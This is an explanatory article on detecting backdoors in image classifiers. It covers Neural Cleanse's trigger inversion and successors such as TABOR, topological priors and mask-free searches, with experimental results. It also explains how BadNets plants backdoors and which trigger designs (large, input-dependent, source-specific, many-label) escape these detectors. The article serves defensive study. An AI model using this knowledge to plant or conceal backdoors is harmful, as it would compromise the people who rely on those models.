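# Detectors built on Neural Cleanse: how they search for backdoors and the limits they share

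## How Neural Cleanse searches for a backdoor

Neural Cleanse, proposed by Wang, Yao and colleagues in 2019, is a method for checking whether an image classifier contains a backdoor. An image classifier is a neural network that takes a picture and outputs one label from a fixed list. A backdoor is hidden behaviour, trained or written into a model, that appears only when an input carries a particular pattern or feature, called the trigger. Neural Cleanse looks for a backdoor without knowing the trigger. For each label, it searches for the smallest pattern that makes the classifier assign that label to every picture, then checks whether one label needs a suspiciously small pattern.

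Researchers now call this kind of reconstruction trigger inversion, and still use it. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) describe the results of a multi-year programme at IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, in which teams competed to detect backdoors. They call trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in those competitions, especially once the models grew large.

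### Backdoors and why ordinary tests miss them

Suppose a company obtains a classifier that recognises traffic signs about as well as any other model, but outputs "speed limit" whenever a sign has a certain small sticker on it. Wang uses this example in the conference slides for *Neural Cleanse*, where stop, yield and do-not-enter signs are all misclassified as "speed limit". The sticker is the trigger, and "speed limit" is the target label, the output the attacker wants for inputs that carry the trigger. A label with a backdoor is called an infected label.

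*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) showed a simple way to plant a backdoor. The attacker chooses a trigger and a target label, pastes the trigger onto some of the training images, changes the labels of those images to the target label, and trains the network as usual. The network learns the ordinary task from the unaltered images. From the altered ones, it learns to predict the target label whenever the trigger is present, whatever else the image shows. In one experiment, the trigger was a sticker about the size of a Post-it note, and the target label was a speed-limit sign. The backdoored models classified more than 90% of stop signs with a sticker as speed-limit signs. This figure is the attack success rate, the share of inputs with a trigger that the model assigns to the target label. Gu and colleagues also stuck a real yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and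 photographed it, and the model labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

The usual check on a bought or downloaded model is to measure its accuracy on pictures it did not see in training. Those pictures carry no trigger, so they don't activate the backdoor. A model backdoored with the yellow-square sticker had an average accuracy of 89.3% on ordinary signs, against 90.0% for a model trained without a backdoor. In a simpler test on handwritten digits, some of the backdoored networks made slightly fewer mistakes on clean images than the network without a backdoor. The owner also can't test every possible sticker.

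Someone has to plant a backdoor in a model, and its trigger then works on arbitrary pictures. An adversarial example, by contrast, is a picture that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, so that a particular model gets it wrong. The alteration usually works only on that picture, and it exploits a model that nobody has tampered with.

Wang and colleagues assume that the defender has the trained model, some clean samples (correctly labelled inputs without triggers) and enough computing power to run and modify the network. The defender does not have the poisoned training images and does not know the trigger, the target label or whether there is a backdoor. A company that outsourced its training or downloaded a model could be in this position. It could throw a suspicious model away, but Wang and colleagues point out that it may lack the data or expertise to train another, so they also wanted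 a way to repair the model.

### The search for one label

To search for a trigger, one first needs a formula for what a trigger does to a picture. Neural Cleanse uses this one:

x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·Δ

Here x is the original image and x′ is the same image with the trigger applied. The pattern, Δ, holds a colour value for every pixel. The mask, m, holds one number between 0 and 1 for every pixel, shared by all colour channels. The pattern's colour replaces the original where m is 1, the original stays where m is 0, and the two blend for values in between. For example, a white 4 × 4 sticker on a 32 × 32 image is a mask with 16 ones and 1,008 zeros, and a pattern that is white at those 16 positions.

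The attacks that Wang and colleagues wanted to detect use only masks of zeros and ones. Neural Cleanse allows fractional values so that its search can change the mask and pattern in many small steps and calculate at each step which direction improves the result.

For a candidate label y<sub>t</sub>, the search looks for the mask and pattern that make the following sum as small as possible over the clean images x:

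ℓ(y<sub>t</sub>, f(x′)) + λ·|m|

In the first term, f(x′) is the model's output for the image with the trigger, and ℓ is the cross-entropy, a standard measure of classification error. This loss is small when the model confidently assigns the altered image to y<sub>t</sub>. In the second term, |m| is the L1 norm of the mask, the sum of its values. For a mask of zeros and ones, this is the number of pixels the trigger replaces. The objective contains no penalty on Δ, so the pattern can take any colours. The weight λ sets how much a small mask matters compared with a successful one.

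Choosing λ is delicate. If it is too large, the mask shrinks until the trigger stops working. If it is too small, the trigger works but covers far more of the picture than it needs to, and its size then means little. Wang and colleagues therefore adjust λ during the search so that the trigger keeps sending more than 99% of the clean images to the candidate label. Wang (2018), in *visualizer.py*, the file of the authors' code that runs the search, implements this as a feedback rule:

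- λ starts at zero, so at first only the classification error counts. Once the trigger has reached 99% success for ten rounds in a row, λ takes a small positive starting value.
- After that, ten successive rounds at or above 99% raise λ by a fixed factor, which puts more pressure on the mask to shrink. Ten successive rounds below 99% cut λ by a larger factor.
- The program keeps the smallest mask so far that reached 99%, and it can stop early once that mask has almost ceased to shrink.

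The search is roughly equivalent to finding the smallest mask that works on 99% of the images. Wang and colleagues found that the exact threshold made little difference to detection.

### From one label to a verdict

The defender first treats one label as if it were the attacker's target and runs the search just described, then repeats this for every label. A traffic-sign model with 43 labels therefore yields 43 candidate triggers. For a face-recognition model with 1,283 labels, the full scan took 5.2 hours on one graphics processor, but dropping unpromising labels early cut that to 1.3 hours. Finally, the defender compares the sizes of the candidate triggers and looks for one that is abnormally small. The anomaly index measures how far the smallest trigger is from the median trigger size, in units of typical spread, and a value above 2 counts as suspicious. If a label stands out, the model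 is probably infected, that label is the probable target, and its candidate trigger gives an idea of what the attacker's trigger does.

Why should an infected label stand out? The search always finds something, even in a clean model, because replacing enough of any picture will eventually change its label. The argument is about how much has to change. Write |T<sub>t</sub>| for the size of the planted trigger and δ<sub>t</sub> for the size of the smallest change that sends all inputs to label t. Wang and colleagues then reason that

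δ<sub>t</sub> ≤ |T<sub>t</sub>| ≪ δ<sub>i</sub> for every uninfected label i.

The first inequality is nearly a logical necessity. The planted trigger already sends all inputs to its label, so the smallest pattern that does this cannot be larger than the planted one. In practice the inequality holds only approximately, because the search requires 99% success while some of the planted triggers in the experiments reached only about 97%, and because the search may stop before reaching the true minimum.

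The second inequality could be false. It holds if the attacker keeps the trigger small to avoid notice, and if moving inputs to a label with no backdoor takes a big change. The Neural Cleanse paper illustrates why the second condition should usually hold. Imagine the inputs of three classes, A, B and C, laid out along a line. In a clean model, an input from C has to cross all of B to be classified as A. A backdoor towards A adds a new direction, and any input that moves a short way along it is classified as A, wherever it started. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) describes this as a shortcut that exploits the sparsity of the input space. Most combinations of pixels never occur in real pictures, so an attacker can attach a label to some of them without disturbing normal classification.

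### What the experiments found

Wang and colleagues tested the method on six infected models and their clean counterparts. They trained four of the infected models themselves with the BadNets recipe, altering 10% to 20% of the training images. These four models recognise handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset), German traffic signs (GTSRB) and faces (YouTube Face and PubFig). Their trigger was a white square in the bottom right corner that covered roughly 1% of the picture. The other two, Trojan Square and Trojan Watermark, are face-recognition models from an earlier paper on the Trojan Attack. In this attack, the attacker doesn't use the original training data, but designs a trigger that strongly activates particular neurons and builds the backdoor on this connection. The triggers in these two models each cover 7% of the picture.

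All six infected models had an anomaly index above 3, and all the clean models stayed below 2. In each infected model, the infected label had the smallest trigger. The table gives trigger sizes as L1 norms of the mask. Its last two columns give the attack success rate of the original trigger before and after the repair that Wang and colleagues call unlearning.

| Model | Labels | Planted trigger | Reconstructed trigger | Success before repair | Success after repair |
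|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 16 | 12.0 | 99.9% | 0.6% |
| GTSRB | 43 | 16 | 14.7 | 97.4% | 0.1% |
| YouTube Face | 1,283 | 25 | 22.8 | 97.2% | 6.7% |
| PubFig | 65 | 576 | 171.1 | 97.0% | 6.1% |
| Trojan Square | 2,622 | 3,481 | 311.2 | 99.9% | 3.7% |
| Trojan Watermark | 2,622 | 3,598 | 574.2 | 97.6% | 0.0% |

The method was less exact about which labels were infected. It always flagged the right label, but it also flagged 23 uninfected labels in YouTube Face and one in Trojan Square. The Neural Cleanse paper does not treat this as much of a problem, because those labels are easier to reach than the others and a user may want to know about them. That is fair, but a defender trying to identify the attacker's target in YouTube Face would still have 24 candidates to check.

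These experiments ran the search on the models' training images, which a buyer often won't have. Repeating the detection test with half of the held-out test images separated the infected and clean models just as clearly. Still, six infected models is a small sample, and a white square in a fixed corner is about the easiest trigger for the method to find.

In the four BadNets models, the reconstructed trigger sits in the same corner as the planted one and looks roughly similar, with some pixels missing and some colours different. Wang and colleagues explain that the model may not have learned the trigger's exact shape and colour, and that the penalty on mask size removes any pixel the backdoor doesn't need. In the two Trojan models, the reconstructed trigger appears in a different part of the picture and looks nothing like the original. It is about eleven times smaller than the original in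 one model and six times smaller in the other.

The Neural Cleanse paper also compares the triggers by their effect inside the network. It takes the 1% of neurons in the second-to-last layer that respond most strongly to each trigger and measures the overlap between the two sets, from 0 (no neurons in common) to 1 (identical sets). The overlap was between 0.58 and 0.89 for the BadNets models but only 0.10 and 0.12 for the Trojan models. So detection does not require recovering the attacker's trigger, only finding some small pattern that makes the model output the infected label.

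### Harder backdoors

Wang and colleagues also tested Neural Cleanse on backdoors that might be harder to detect, and the results give a first idea of its limits. When they made the trigger pattern more complicated by replacing the white square with a square of randomly coloured pixels, the method still detected the backdoor in all four BadNets models.

Neural Cleanse can miss large triggers. The paper tested this on the traffic-sign model by enlarging the white square in steps from 4 × 4 to 16 × 16 pixels. Beyond 14 × 14, about 19% of the picture, the reconstructed trigger was no longer clearly smaller than those of the clean labels, and the anomaly index fell below the threshold. The limit was 18% of the picture for MNIST and 39% for YouTube Face. The paper attributes the difference to the number of labels. When a model has more labels, the clean ones tend to need larger triggers, so an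 infected label's trigger can be larger and still look small by comparison.

An attacker can also infect several labels, each with its own trigger. In the traffic-sign model, detection became very difficult once more than 8 of the 43 labels were infected. Detection still worked with up to 3 of 10 labels infected in MNIST, 24 of 65 in PubFig and 375 of 1,283 in YouTube Face. The comparison in the third step fails because a small trigger is no longer unusual when many labels have one. The search still recovered the right trigger for each infected label, and in the traffic-sign model those triggers were all smaller than the ones for clean labels. A defender could inspect the triggers by eye, or repair every label as a precaution. In a test with all 43 labels infected, repairing every label reduced the average attack success rate to 2.83%.

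Several triggers can also share one target label. The Neural Cleanse paper tested this with nine white squares planted in the traffic-sign model, each in a different position and all leading to the same label. A single run found and repaired only one trigger, as expected, because the method searches for the single smallest pattern. Three rounds of detection and repair brought the success rate of all nine below 5%.

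The paper's evidence seems weakest for the last case, the source-specific backdoor, which works only on inputs from certain classes. If a sticker changes how the model classifies stop signs but no other signs, then no small pattern sends *all* inputs to the target label, and the upper bound no longer holds. Wang and colleagues suggest searching every pair of source and target labels separately, using only images from the source class. This worked on MNIST with a backdoor for one such pair, but MNIST has only 90 pairs. The change multiplies the running time by the number of labels, so the 5.2-hour scan of YouTube Face would take about nine months. They mention a divide-and-conquer scheme that would reduce the extra factor to the logarithm of the number of labels, but they left its evaluation to future work.

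### Removing the backdoor

A defender can use the reconstructed trigger in three ways. The first is to build a filter that rejects inputs which activate the backdoor's neurons. Set to reject 5% of clean inputs by mistake, the filter missed fewer than 2% of triggered inputs in the BadNets models but 28.5% in the worse of the two Trojan models. The second is pruning, which switches those neurons off. It worked on the BadNets models when the right layer was chosen, but in Trojan Square the original trigger still succeeded 87.3% of the time after 30% of the neurons had been pruned. The third and best is unlearning, in which the defender pastes the reconstructed trigger onto some clean images, keeps their correct labels, and trains the model briefly on the mixture. The last column of the table shows the results; accuracy fell by at most 3.6 percentage points. The BadNets models needed the trigger,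 since the same training on clean images alone left attack success above 93%. In the Trojan models, clean images alone accounted for most of the improvement. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020) warns that removal becomes much less effective when the reconstructed trigger differs from the original. Even a good match may not be enough, because *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (Abad, Franch and colleagues, 2026) found that other patterns can still activate a backdoor after a defence has neutralised the known trigger. Reese and colleagues list complete removal among the problems that remain unsolved.

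### The assumptions behind the method

Some of the method's assumptions are explicit in the original paper, and others follow from the formula and the comparison of sizes. Critics drew attention to them early. Veldanda and Garg (2020), in *On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses*, counted restrictive assumptions about the trigger among the common faults of backdoor defences, Neural Cleanse included. There are five that matter most:

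1. **The trigger is small.** The third step recognises a backdoor only by the small size of its trigger. A large trigger can yield a reconstruction as big as those for clean labels, as happened in the traffic-sign model.

2. **The trigger is fixed.** The search looks for one mask and one pattern that work on every image. If the trigger changes from image to image, there may be no such pair to find. Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, conclude that many classical reconstruction tools work against reusable patches but struggle with triggers that depend on the input.

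3. **The trigger works on inputs from all classes.** Without this there is no upper bound on the change that sends every input to the target label. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) reports that most defences are ineffective against source-specific backdoors. The assumption also covers the attacker's aim, which is to send all these inputs to the same label. A backdoor that turns each digit into the next one up does not fit.

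4. **The trigger lives in pixels.** The formula can only replace or blend pixel values at fixed positions. A slight warping of the whole image, or a photographic filter that shifts its colours, changes each picture in a way that depends on the picture, and no single mask and pattern can express that compactly.

5. **The backdoor infects a minority of labels.** The anomaly index compares each label with the median, so it needs most labels to be clean. In practice the limit can come well before half: in the traffic-sign model it came at about a fifth.

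## Adding constraints on what the trigger may look like

Neural Cleanse scores a candidate trigger only on whether it works and how small it is. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *TABOR*, argued that this is not enough. They planted backdoors in 40 image classifiers, using triggers of different sizes and shapes in different corners of the picture, and concluded that Neural Cleanse almost completely fails under this variation. In their results table, Neural Cleanse misses the backdoor in 14 of 20 traffic-sign models (nine of the ten with a square trigger and five of the ten with a logo) and flags only a wrong label in one more. It misses 18 of 20 in models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs of everyday things. It also raises a false alarm on the one clean traffic-sign model.

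These numbers are surprisingly bad, because Wang and colleagues had detected white squares of up to 14 × 14 pixels on the same traffic-sign data. Guo and colleagues used the BadNets method to plant five white squares, ranging from 6 × 6 to 14 × 14 pixels, in the bottom right corner, and Neural Cleanse missed all of them in their runs. They don't explain the difference, but they report that Neural Cleanse did find the 8 × 8 square in a deeper network. The failures therefore probably depend partly on details of the training and the search, and not only on the triggers. A detector that depends so heavily on these details still has a problem, and Guo and colleagues offer a plausible explanation for it.

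### Why the plain search finds the wrong pattern

For a deep network, the sum that Neural Cleanse minimises has many local minima, points where no small change to the mask or pattern helps even though a better solution exists elsewhere. The optimiser ends up in one of them whether or not the model has a backdoor. To see what these solutions look like, Guo and colleagues trained one clean and one infected traffic-sign classifier and examined the triggers that the search returned. They describe several faults:

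- Some patterns were far too large, or consisted of pixels scattered over the whole picture. The large ones typically did not overlap with the planted trigger at all.
- Some were compact and of a believable size, but lay on top of the traffic sign. Such a patch changes the output because it hides the object.
- Some covered the planted trigger but spread well beyond it. These lead to the right verdict but give a poor picture of the trigger.

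The scattered patterns result from how Neural Cleanse measures size. The penalty |m| adds up the mask values and ignores where they lie. Sixteen pixels scattered across the picture get the same penalty as a 4 × 4 square, and so does a 5% tint over 320 pixels. Only the square looks like a sticker, but nothing in the objective favours it.

The search can also find a real feature of the target class. *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning* (Tao, Shen and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a person who wears the same unusual glasses in all of their photographs in a face dataset. The glasses alone may then make the model output that person's name. A pattern that works although nobody planted it is called a natural trigger, and it can be as small and neat as a planted one.

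### TABOR's four penalties

TABOR keeps the mask, the pattern and the label-by-label search. It replaces the single size penalty with four terms, so that the search for label y<sub>t</sub> minimises

ℓ(y<sub>t</sub>, f(x′)) + R<sub>1</sub> + R<sub>2</sub> + R<sub>3</sub> + R<sub>4</sub>

over the clean images. Each term has its own target among the faults listed above.

R<sub>1</sub> is meant to remove oversized patterns:

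R<sub>1</sub> = λ<sub>1</sub>·E(m) + λ<sub>2</sub>·E((1 − m)·Δ)

E is the elastic net, the sum of the L1 norm and the L2 norm (the square root of the summed squares). The first term of the penalty limits the area of the mask, much as Neural Cleanse does. The second term penalises colour where the mask is weak. Where m is 0, the colour has no effect on the picture, so the search can set it to zero without changing the result. Where m is 0.3, the pixel is partly transparent, and the penalty discourages leaving it that way.

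R<sub>2</sub> is meant to remove scattered patterns:

R<sub>2</sub> = λ<sub>3</sub>·s(m) + λ<sub>4</sub>·s((1 − m)·Δ)

Here s is the sum of the squared differences between neighbouring pixels, both across and down. In a mask of zeros and ones, a 4 × 4 square in the middle of the picture has 16 places where a one borders a zero, so s is 16. Sixteen isolated pixels have four such borders each, so s is 64. The two masks have the same L1 norm, but this term penalizes the scattered one four times as much.

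R<sub>3</sub> deals with patches that hide the object:

R<sub>3</sub> = λ<sub>5</sub>·ℓ(y, f((1 − m)·x))

Here, y is the correct label of x, and (1 − m)·x is the original picture with the masked region cut out. The loss is small if the mask covers a corner of the background, because the model still recognises the sign, but large if the mask covers the sign itself and recognition fails.

R<sub>4</sub> is for patterns that spread beyond the planted trigger:

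R<sub>4</sub> = λ<sub>6</sub>·ℓ(y<sub>t</sub>, f(m·Δ))

The input m·Δ is the trigger alone on an empty picture, and the loss is small if the model still assigns it to the target label. Guo and colleagues derive this loss term from methods that explain a network's output by finding the smallest set of pixels sufficient to produce it. In an infected model, that set should be the trigger. The term doesn't penalize extra pixels, so it can trim them only in combination with the size penalty. It also doesn't rule out real features of the target class, such as a pair of glasses that is enough to identify a person.

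The six weights start small. After each round of optimisation, the program checks how often the candidate trigger works. It multiplies all the weights by a fixed factor if the rate reaches a threshold, and divides them by that factor otherwise. This continues until the penalty terms stop changing.

### Scoring the candidates

The penalties make false triggers rarer, but the search still returns something for every label. Neural Cleanse would now compare the mask sizes. Guo and colleagues found that size separates real triggers from false ones very poorly, and they replaced it with a score built from the same ideas as the penalties:

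A = log(area) + log(roughness) − log(p<sub>attack</sub>) − log(p<sub>crop</sub>) − log(p<sub>alone</sub>)

The area is the share of the picture that the trigger covers, and the roughness is s applied to the trigger's outline, scaled by the size of the picture. The three rates measure how often the trigger changes the model's output, how often the model is right after the trigger has been cut out, and how well it classifies the important features of the triggered picture on their own. Because of the logarithms, the score depends on a product, so halving the roughness offsets doubling the area. TABOR then applies the outlier test from Neural Cleanse to these scores instead of the mask sizes, looking for a label whose score is abnormally low.

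### What TABOR's experiments found

The 2019 experiments used a network with six convolutional layers, trained on 43 classes of German traffic signs at 32 × 32 pixels, and VGG16, a larger standard architecture, trained on 50 ImageNet classes at 224 × 224 pixels. The triggers were plain squares in the top left or bottom right corner and the Firefox logo in the top right or bottom left. Each pairing of trigger and corner came in five sizes, from 6 × 6 to 14 × 14 pixels for traffic signs and from 20 × 20 to 100 × 100 for ImageNet. Each dataset therefore had 20 infected models, plus one clean model.

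Guo and colleagues report that TABOR found the planted backdoor in all 40 infected models and flagged neither of the two clean ones, although it often flagged additional labels in the infected models. Its recovered triggers also usually matched the planted ones better than Neural Cleanse's did. They measured the match between the recovered and planted masks with an F1 score, which combines how much of the recovered mask is correct with how much of the planted one it covers, and equals 1 for a perfect match. For the 8 × 8 square in the bottom right corner of the traffic signs, Neural Cleanse scored 0.58 and TABOR scored 0.97. Large logos on ImageNet were much harder to recover. TABOR scored only 0.08 for the 80 × 80 logo in the bottom left corner, though it still flagged the right label.

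When a model had two backdoors leading to different labels, TABOR found both. When both led to the same label, it recovered only one trigger, as Neural Cleanse did. Once the models had unlearned that trigger, a second run of TABOR found the other in the traffic-sign model but not in the ImageNet model. Both methods detected a backdoor planted with the Trojan Attack in a face-recognition model, but neither recovered its trigger well.

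The version published in 2020, *Towards Inspecting and Eliminating Trojan Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, differs more from the preprint than one might expect. Guo and colleagues now examined false triggers on five datasets and listed only two faults, excessive size and spreading beyond the planted trigger. They dropped the smoothness and cropping terms. The idea behind R<sub>4</sub> became a separate pruning step, which runs after the search and looks for the smallest part of the recovered trigger that still works. The score changed too:

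A = log((|m| − |m̂|)/d²) − log(p<sub>attack</sub>)

Here m̂ is the mask after pruning and d² is the number of pixels. Pruning removes little from a real trigger and much from a false one, so a real trigger should get a low score. The score no longer depends directly on the trigger's size.

The new tests covered 112 models, mainly 20 infected models for each of the five datasets, with triggers that again varied in shape, size and position. The table shows in how many of the 20 models each method flagged the right label. The middle column is for the search from Neural Cleanse combined with TABOR's new score, and the last two columns give the average overlap between the recovered trigger and the planted one.

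| Dataset | Neural Cleanse | Neural Cleanse search, TABOR score | TABOR | Overlap, Neural Cleanse | Overlap, TABOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 16 | 19 | 20 | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 5 | 11 | 20 | 0.45 | 0.64 |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 2 | 15 | 20 | 0.11 | 0.42 |
| LFW (faces) | 16 | 19 | 20 | 0.19 | 0.26 |
| YouTube Face | 15 | 18 | 20 | 0.17 | 0.27 |

In total, Neural Cleanse found the right label in 54 of the 100 models, the combination in 82, and TABOR in all 100. So 28 of TABOR's 46 extra detections came from changing the score, together with the pruning it needs, and the other 18 came from changing the search. On ImageNet, the new score accounted for 13 of the 18 extra detections. The better masks may have helped more with repair than with detection. After unlearning with TABOR's triggers, the average attack success rate was 1.5% to 11.2%, depending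 on the dataset, compared with 30.3% to 89.6% with Neural Cleanse's triggers. Part of that gap arose because unlearning can't remove backdoors that Neural Cleanse missed.

The evidence on false alarms is much more limited. The tests included only five clean models, one per dataset. TABOR cleared all five, while Neural Cleanse wrongly flagged two. TABOR also flagged labels that had no backdoor in 11 of the 100 infected models. Guo and colleagues regard this as harmless because repairing an extra label is a much smaller problem than missing a backdoor. A buyer who only wants to know whether to trust a model would care more about the results on clean models, and five are too few to estimate a false-alarm rate.

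### Requiring the trigger to be in one piece

TABOR's smoothness term penalizes every stretch of the mask's edge, so it discourages long, thin or jagged triggers as well as scattered pixels. *Trigger Hunting with a Topological Prior for Trojan Detection* (Hu, Lin and colleagues, 2021) uses a constraint designed to keep the trigger together without restricting its shape. The constraint is based on persistent homology, a branch of mathematics that tracks how the pieces of a shape appear and merge.

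One can picture the mask as a landscape in which the height at each pixel is its mask value. Imagine that a flood covers everything and the water slowly sinks. Peaks emerge as islands, and as the water drops further, islands join. The water level at which an island appears is its birth, and the level at which it merges into a higher island is its death. The difference between the two tells how distinct that island is. The topological penalty is

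L<sub>topo</sub>(m) = Σ (birth − death)²

with the sum running over all islands except the most distinct one.

Suppose a mask has peaks of height 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, and the two lower peaks connect to the highest when the threshold drops to 0.2 and 0.1 respectively. The penalty is (0.6 − 0.2)² + (0.5 − 0.1)² = 0.32. The search can reduce it by lowering the two smaller peaks or by raising the mask values between them and the main one, which removes the stray pieces or attaches them. A mask in one piece has no penalty, whether it is a square, a ring or a long line.

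The full objective contains three more terms. One lowers the model's confidence in the correct label, without aiming at any particular wrong one. Another makes successive candidates differ, and the last penalises the mask's average value and its spread across the picture. Hu and colleagues also changed how the detector decides whether a model is infected. They take measurements of the candidate triggers, such as size, number of pieces and success at changing the label, and train a small neural network on these measurements, using models already known to be clean or infected.

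They tested this on the first four rounds of the TrojAI competitions, with about 1,000 traffic-sign models in each. The results are AUC values, which give the probability that a detector scores a random backdoored model above a random clean one, so 0.5 is chance.

| TrojAI round | Neural Cleanse | TABOR | Hu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.89 |
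| 4 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.92 |

The gap is large, but the topological penalty explains little of it. Removing the penalty lowered the AUC in round 4 only from 0.92 to 0.89, which is less than the variation between test runs. Removing the term that makes candidates differ lowered it to 0.85. The penalty probably helps somewhat, because the version with it scored higher at all six training-set sizes Hu and colleagues tried, from 25 models (0.77 against 0.73) to 800. The penalty also cut the search from about 50 steps to about 30. Reese and colleagues, who call the method TopoTrigger, likewise credit both terms.

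Most of the advantage seems to come from the trained network. When Hu and colleagues replaced it with the outlier test from Neural Cleanse, their AUC in round 4 was 0.63, against 0.58 for Neural Cleanse and 0.52 for TABOR. They call all of these results unsatisfactory and acknowledge that labelled example models partly explain their success. A defender with a single downloaded model and no collection of similar ones would get an AUC closer to 0.63 than to 0.92.

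### Searching for pixel changes without a mask

Tao and colleagues instead attribute the problem to the formula for applying a trigger, x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·Δ, in which the search must choose the mask m and the colour Δ together even though they are multiplied. Where the mask is close to 0, changing the colour has almost no effect on the picture, so the search gets little information about which colour would work. Where the colour is close to the original, increasing the mask value has little effect. Tao and colleagues argue that this coupling creates many local minima and leaves many small mask values. They ran Neural Cleanse ten times on a clean classifier for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, looking for a trigger that makes the classifier label planes as dogs. A large share of the mask values lay between 0 and 0.1, yet setting many of these to zero made the trigger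 fail.

Their remedy drops the mask. Each pixel gets two unknowns, b<sub>p</sub> for making it brighter and b<sub>n</sub> for making it darker:

x′ = clip(x + ½(tanh(b<sub>p</sub>) + 1)·M − ½(tanh(b<sub>n</sub>) + 1)·M)

M is the largest possible pixel value, and clip keeps the result within the valid range. The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that flattens out at −1 and 1, so each half of the change runs from 0 to M and is flat at both ends. The search minimises

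ℓ(y<sub>t</sub>, f(x′)) + α·Σ [max<sub>c</sub> ½(tanh(b<sub>p</sub>/γ) + 1) + max<sub>c</sub> ½(tanh(b<sub>n</sub>/γ) + 1)]

where the sum runs over all pixels, max<sub>c</sub> picks the colour channel with the largest change, and γ = 10 makes the curve gentler. The weight α adjusts itself to the success rate during the search.

The design relies on the flat ends. At the lower end, a pixel can stay unchanged even as b varies, so the search can easily settle on no change. A single tanh running from full darkening to full brightening would be steepest at zero, and almost no pixel would stay there.

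On the plane-to-dog task, this search found a trigger that changed 39 pixels and worked on 83% of the test images, while Neural Cleanse's trigger changed 725 pixels and worked on 66%. Across eight pairs of ImageNet classes, the new triggers changed 432 to 822 pixels and worked on 62% of unseen images on average, while Neural Cleanse's changed more than 25,000 pixels, about half the picture, and worked on 42%. Each search took about four minutes, compared with nine for Neural Cleanse. Counting changed pixels favours the new method somewhat, because Neural Cleanse minimises the sum of the mask values instead.

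But all these models were clean. Finding smaller triggers in clean models does not by itself help detection, since the test depends on the gap between infected and clean labels, and a better search shrinks the triggers for both. The direct evidence on detection is more modest. When Tao and colleagues added their search to K-Arm, a later detector based on Neural Cleanse, its accuracy on 300 TrojAI models rose by 2 percentage points from about 90%. On four models whose backdoors respond to a warping of the whole image, their method gave anomaly indices between 2.25 and 3.15, while those from Neural Cleanse were all below 2. A faster version of their method, which replaces tanh in the first equation with simple clipping, was good enough only for clean models. Infected models required the full formula above, perhaps because a backdoor makes a model's decision boundaries more complicated.

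### What the constraints cost

Every added term needs a weight. Neural Cleanse has one, and the original TABOR has six. To test whether the values matter, Guo and colleagues ran TABOR with every combination of two values per weight, a hundredfold apart. They also tried four values for the weight in Neural Cleanse. Detection hardly changed for either method, which they attribute to the automatic adjustment of the weights during the search. This is a reasonable answer, but it comes from tests on one traffic-sign model with an 8 × 8 white square as the trigger. Their main experiments used different settings for different datasets, and the starting value of λ<sub>1</sub> was a thousand times larger for ImageNet than for traffic signs. Hu and colleagues varied the weight of the topological penalty on the round 4 models and also found little effect. The published TABOR has fewer weights, but its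 search is still two to three times slower than Neural Cleanse's.

The more serious drawback is that each constraint also assumes something about the attacker. Penalizing a certain kind of pattern helps when real triggers don't look like that, but steers the search away from them when they do.

The TABOR preprint explicitly considers only geometric shapes and common symbols in the corners of a picture, on the grounds that a trigger in the middle might cover something important and attract attention. But the yellow Post-it note in the BadNets demonstration was stuck on the stop sign itself. TABOR's cropping term would allow a small note like that, because the sign remains recognisable without the covered part, but it would penalise a larger one. The experiments also tested the size penalty only on triggers covering up to about a fifth of the picture, which is roughly the size at which Neural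 Cleanse had already reached its limit on traffic signs.

R<sub>4</sub> implicitly assumes that the trigger works on an empty picture. A source-specific backdoor needs an object from the right class as well as the trigger, so the trigger alone may do nothing. Every backdoor in round 4 of TrojAI was source-specific, and TABOR's AUC there was close to chance. This is consistent with the assumption hurting TABOR but doesn't prove it, because Neural Cleanse has no such term and did only slightly better.

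The topological penalty assumes that the trigger is in one piece, so it doesn't suit a trigger made of two separate stickers. It also doesn't help find colour filters applied to the whole image, another type of trigger in TrojAI. Hu and colleagues had to build a second search for these, with its own formula and penalties. Even Tao and colleagues' formula can represent some triggers better than others. Adding the maximum value to a pixel makes it white in every picture, and subtracting it makes it black, but no fixed addition turns every pixel the same medium grey. The formula can therefore only approximate a grey sticker, although that may be enough for detection.

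Guo and colleagues admit that attackers have an incentive to break their assumptions. They argue that the constraints still make an attack harder, and that a defender who doubts the assumptions can return to the unconstrained search and keep only the new score. In their tests, this fallback found 82 of 100 backdoors, 18 fewer than with the constraints. But all 100 triggers were regular shapes, and the published paper leaves other types largely to future work.

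Later researchers generalised the objection. Wang, Mei and colleagues, in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, argue that searches fail on triggers such as changes of image style because their constraints apply only to pixels. *UNICORN* (2023) attributes the poor generalisation of existing searches to assumptions specific to particular attacks. *BEAGLE* (2023) shows, using several attacks, that a search which works against one may fail against another. A defender who doesn't know the attack can't tell in advance which constraints are safe, and may have to run several searches with different ones.

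## Learning many triggers at once and working without clean data

TABOR and the methods that followed it steer the search towards one good trigger per label. But a backdoored model may respond to many patterns besides the planted one. *Defending Neural Backdoors via Generative Distribution Modeling* (Qiao, Yang and Li, 2019) reports this for a CIFAR-10 classifier with a single planted 3 × 3 pixel trigger. Repeating the trigger search from different random starting points produced very different patterns. These patterns formed a continuous region in the space of possible triggers, and many had a higher attack success rate than the planted trigger.

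The attacker had not trained the model on these other patterns, but the model generalises from the planted trigger as it does from ordinary training pictures. In one case, a model backdoored with a checkerboard also responded to the inverted checkerboard and to some patterns in between. *GangSweep* (Zhu, Ning and colleagues, 2020) approximated the error surface that Neural Cleanse searches and found a large flat area at the bottom. The search has almost no slope to follow there, so its random starting point largely determines which trigger it returns.

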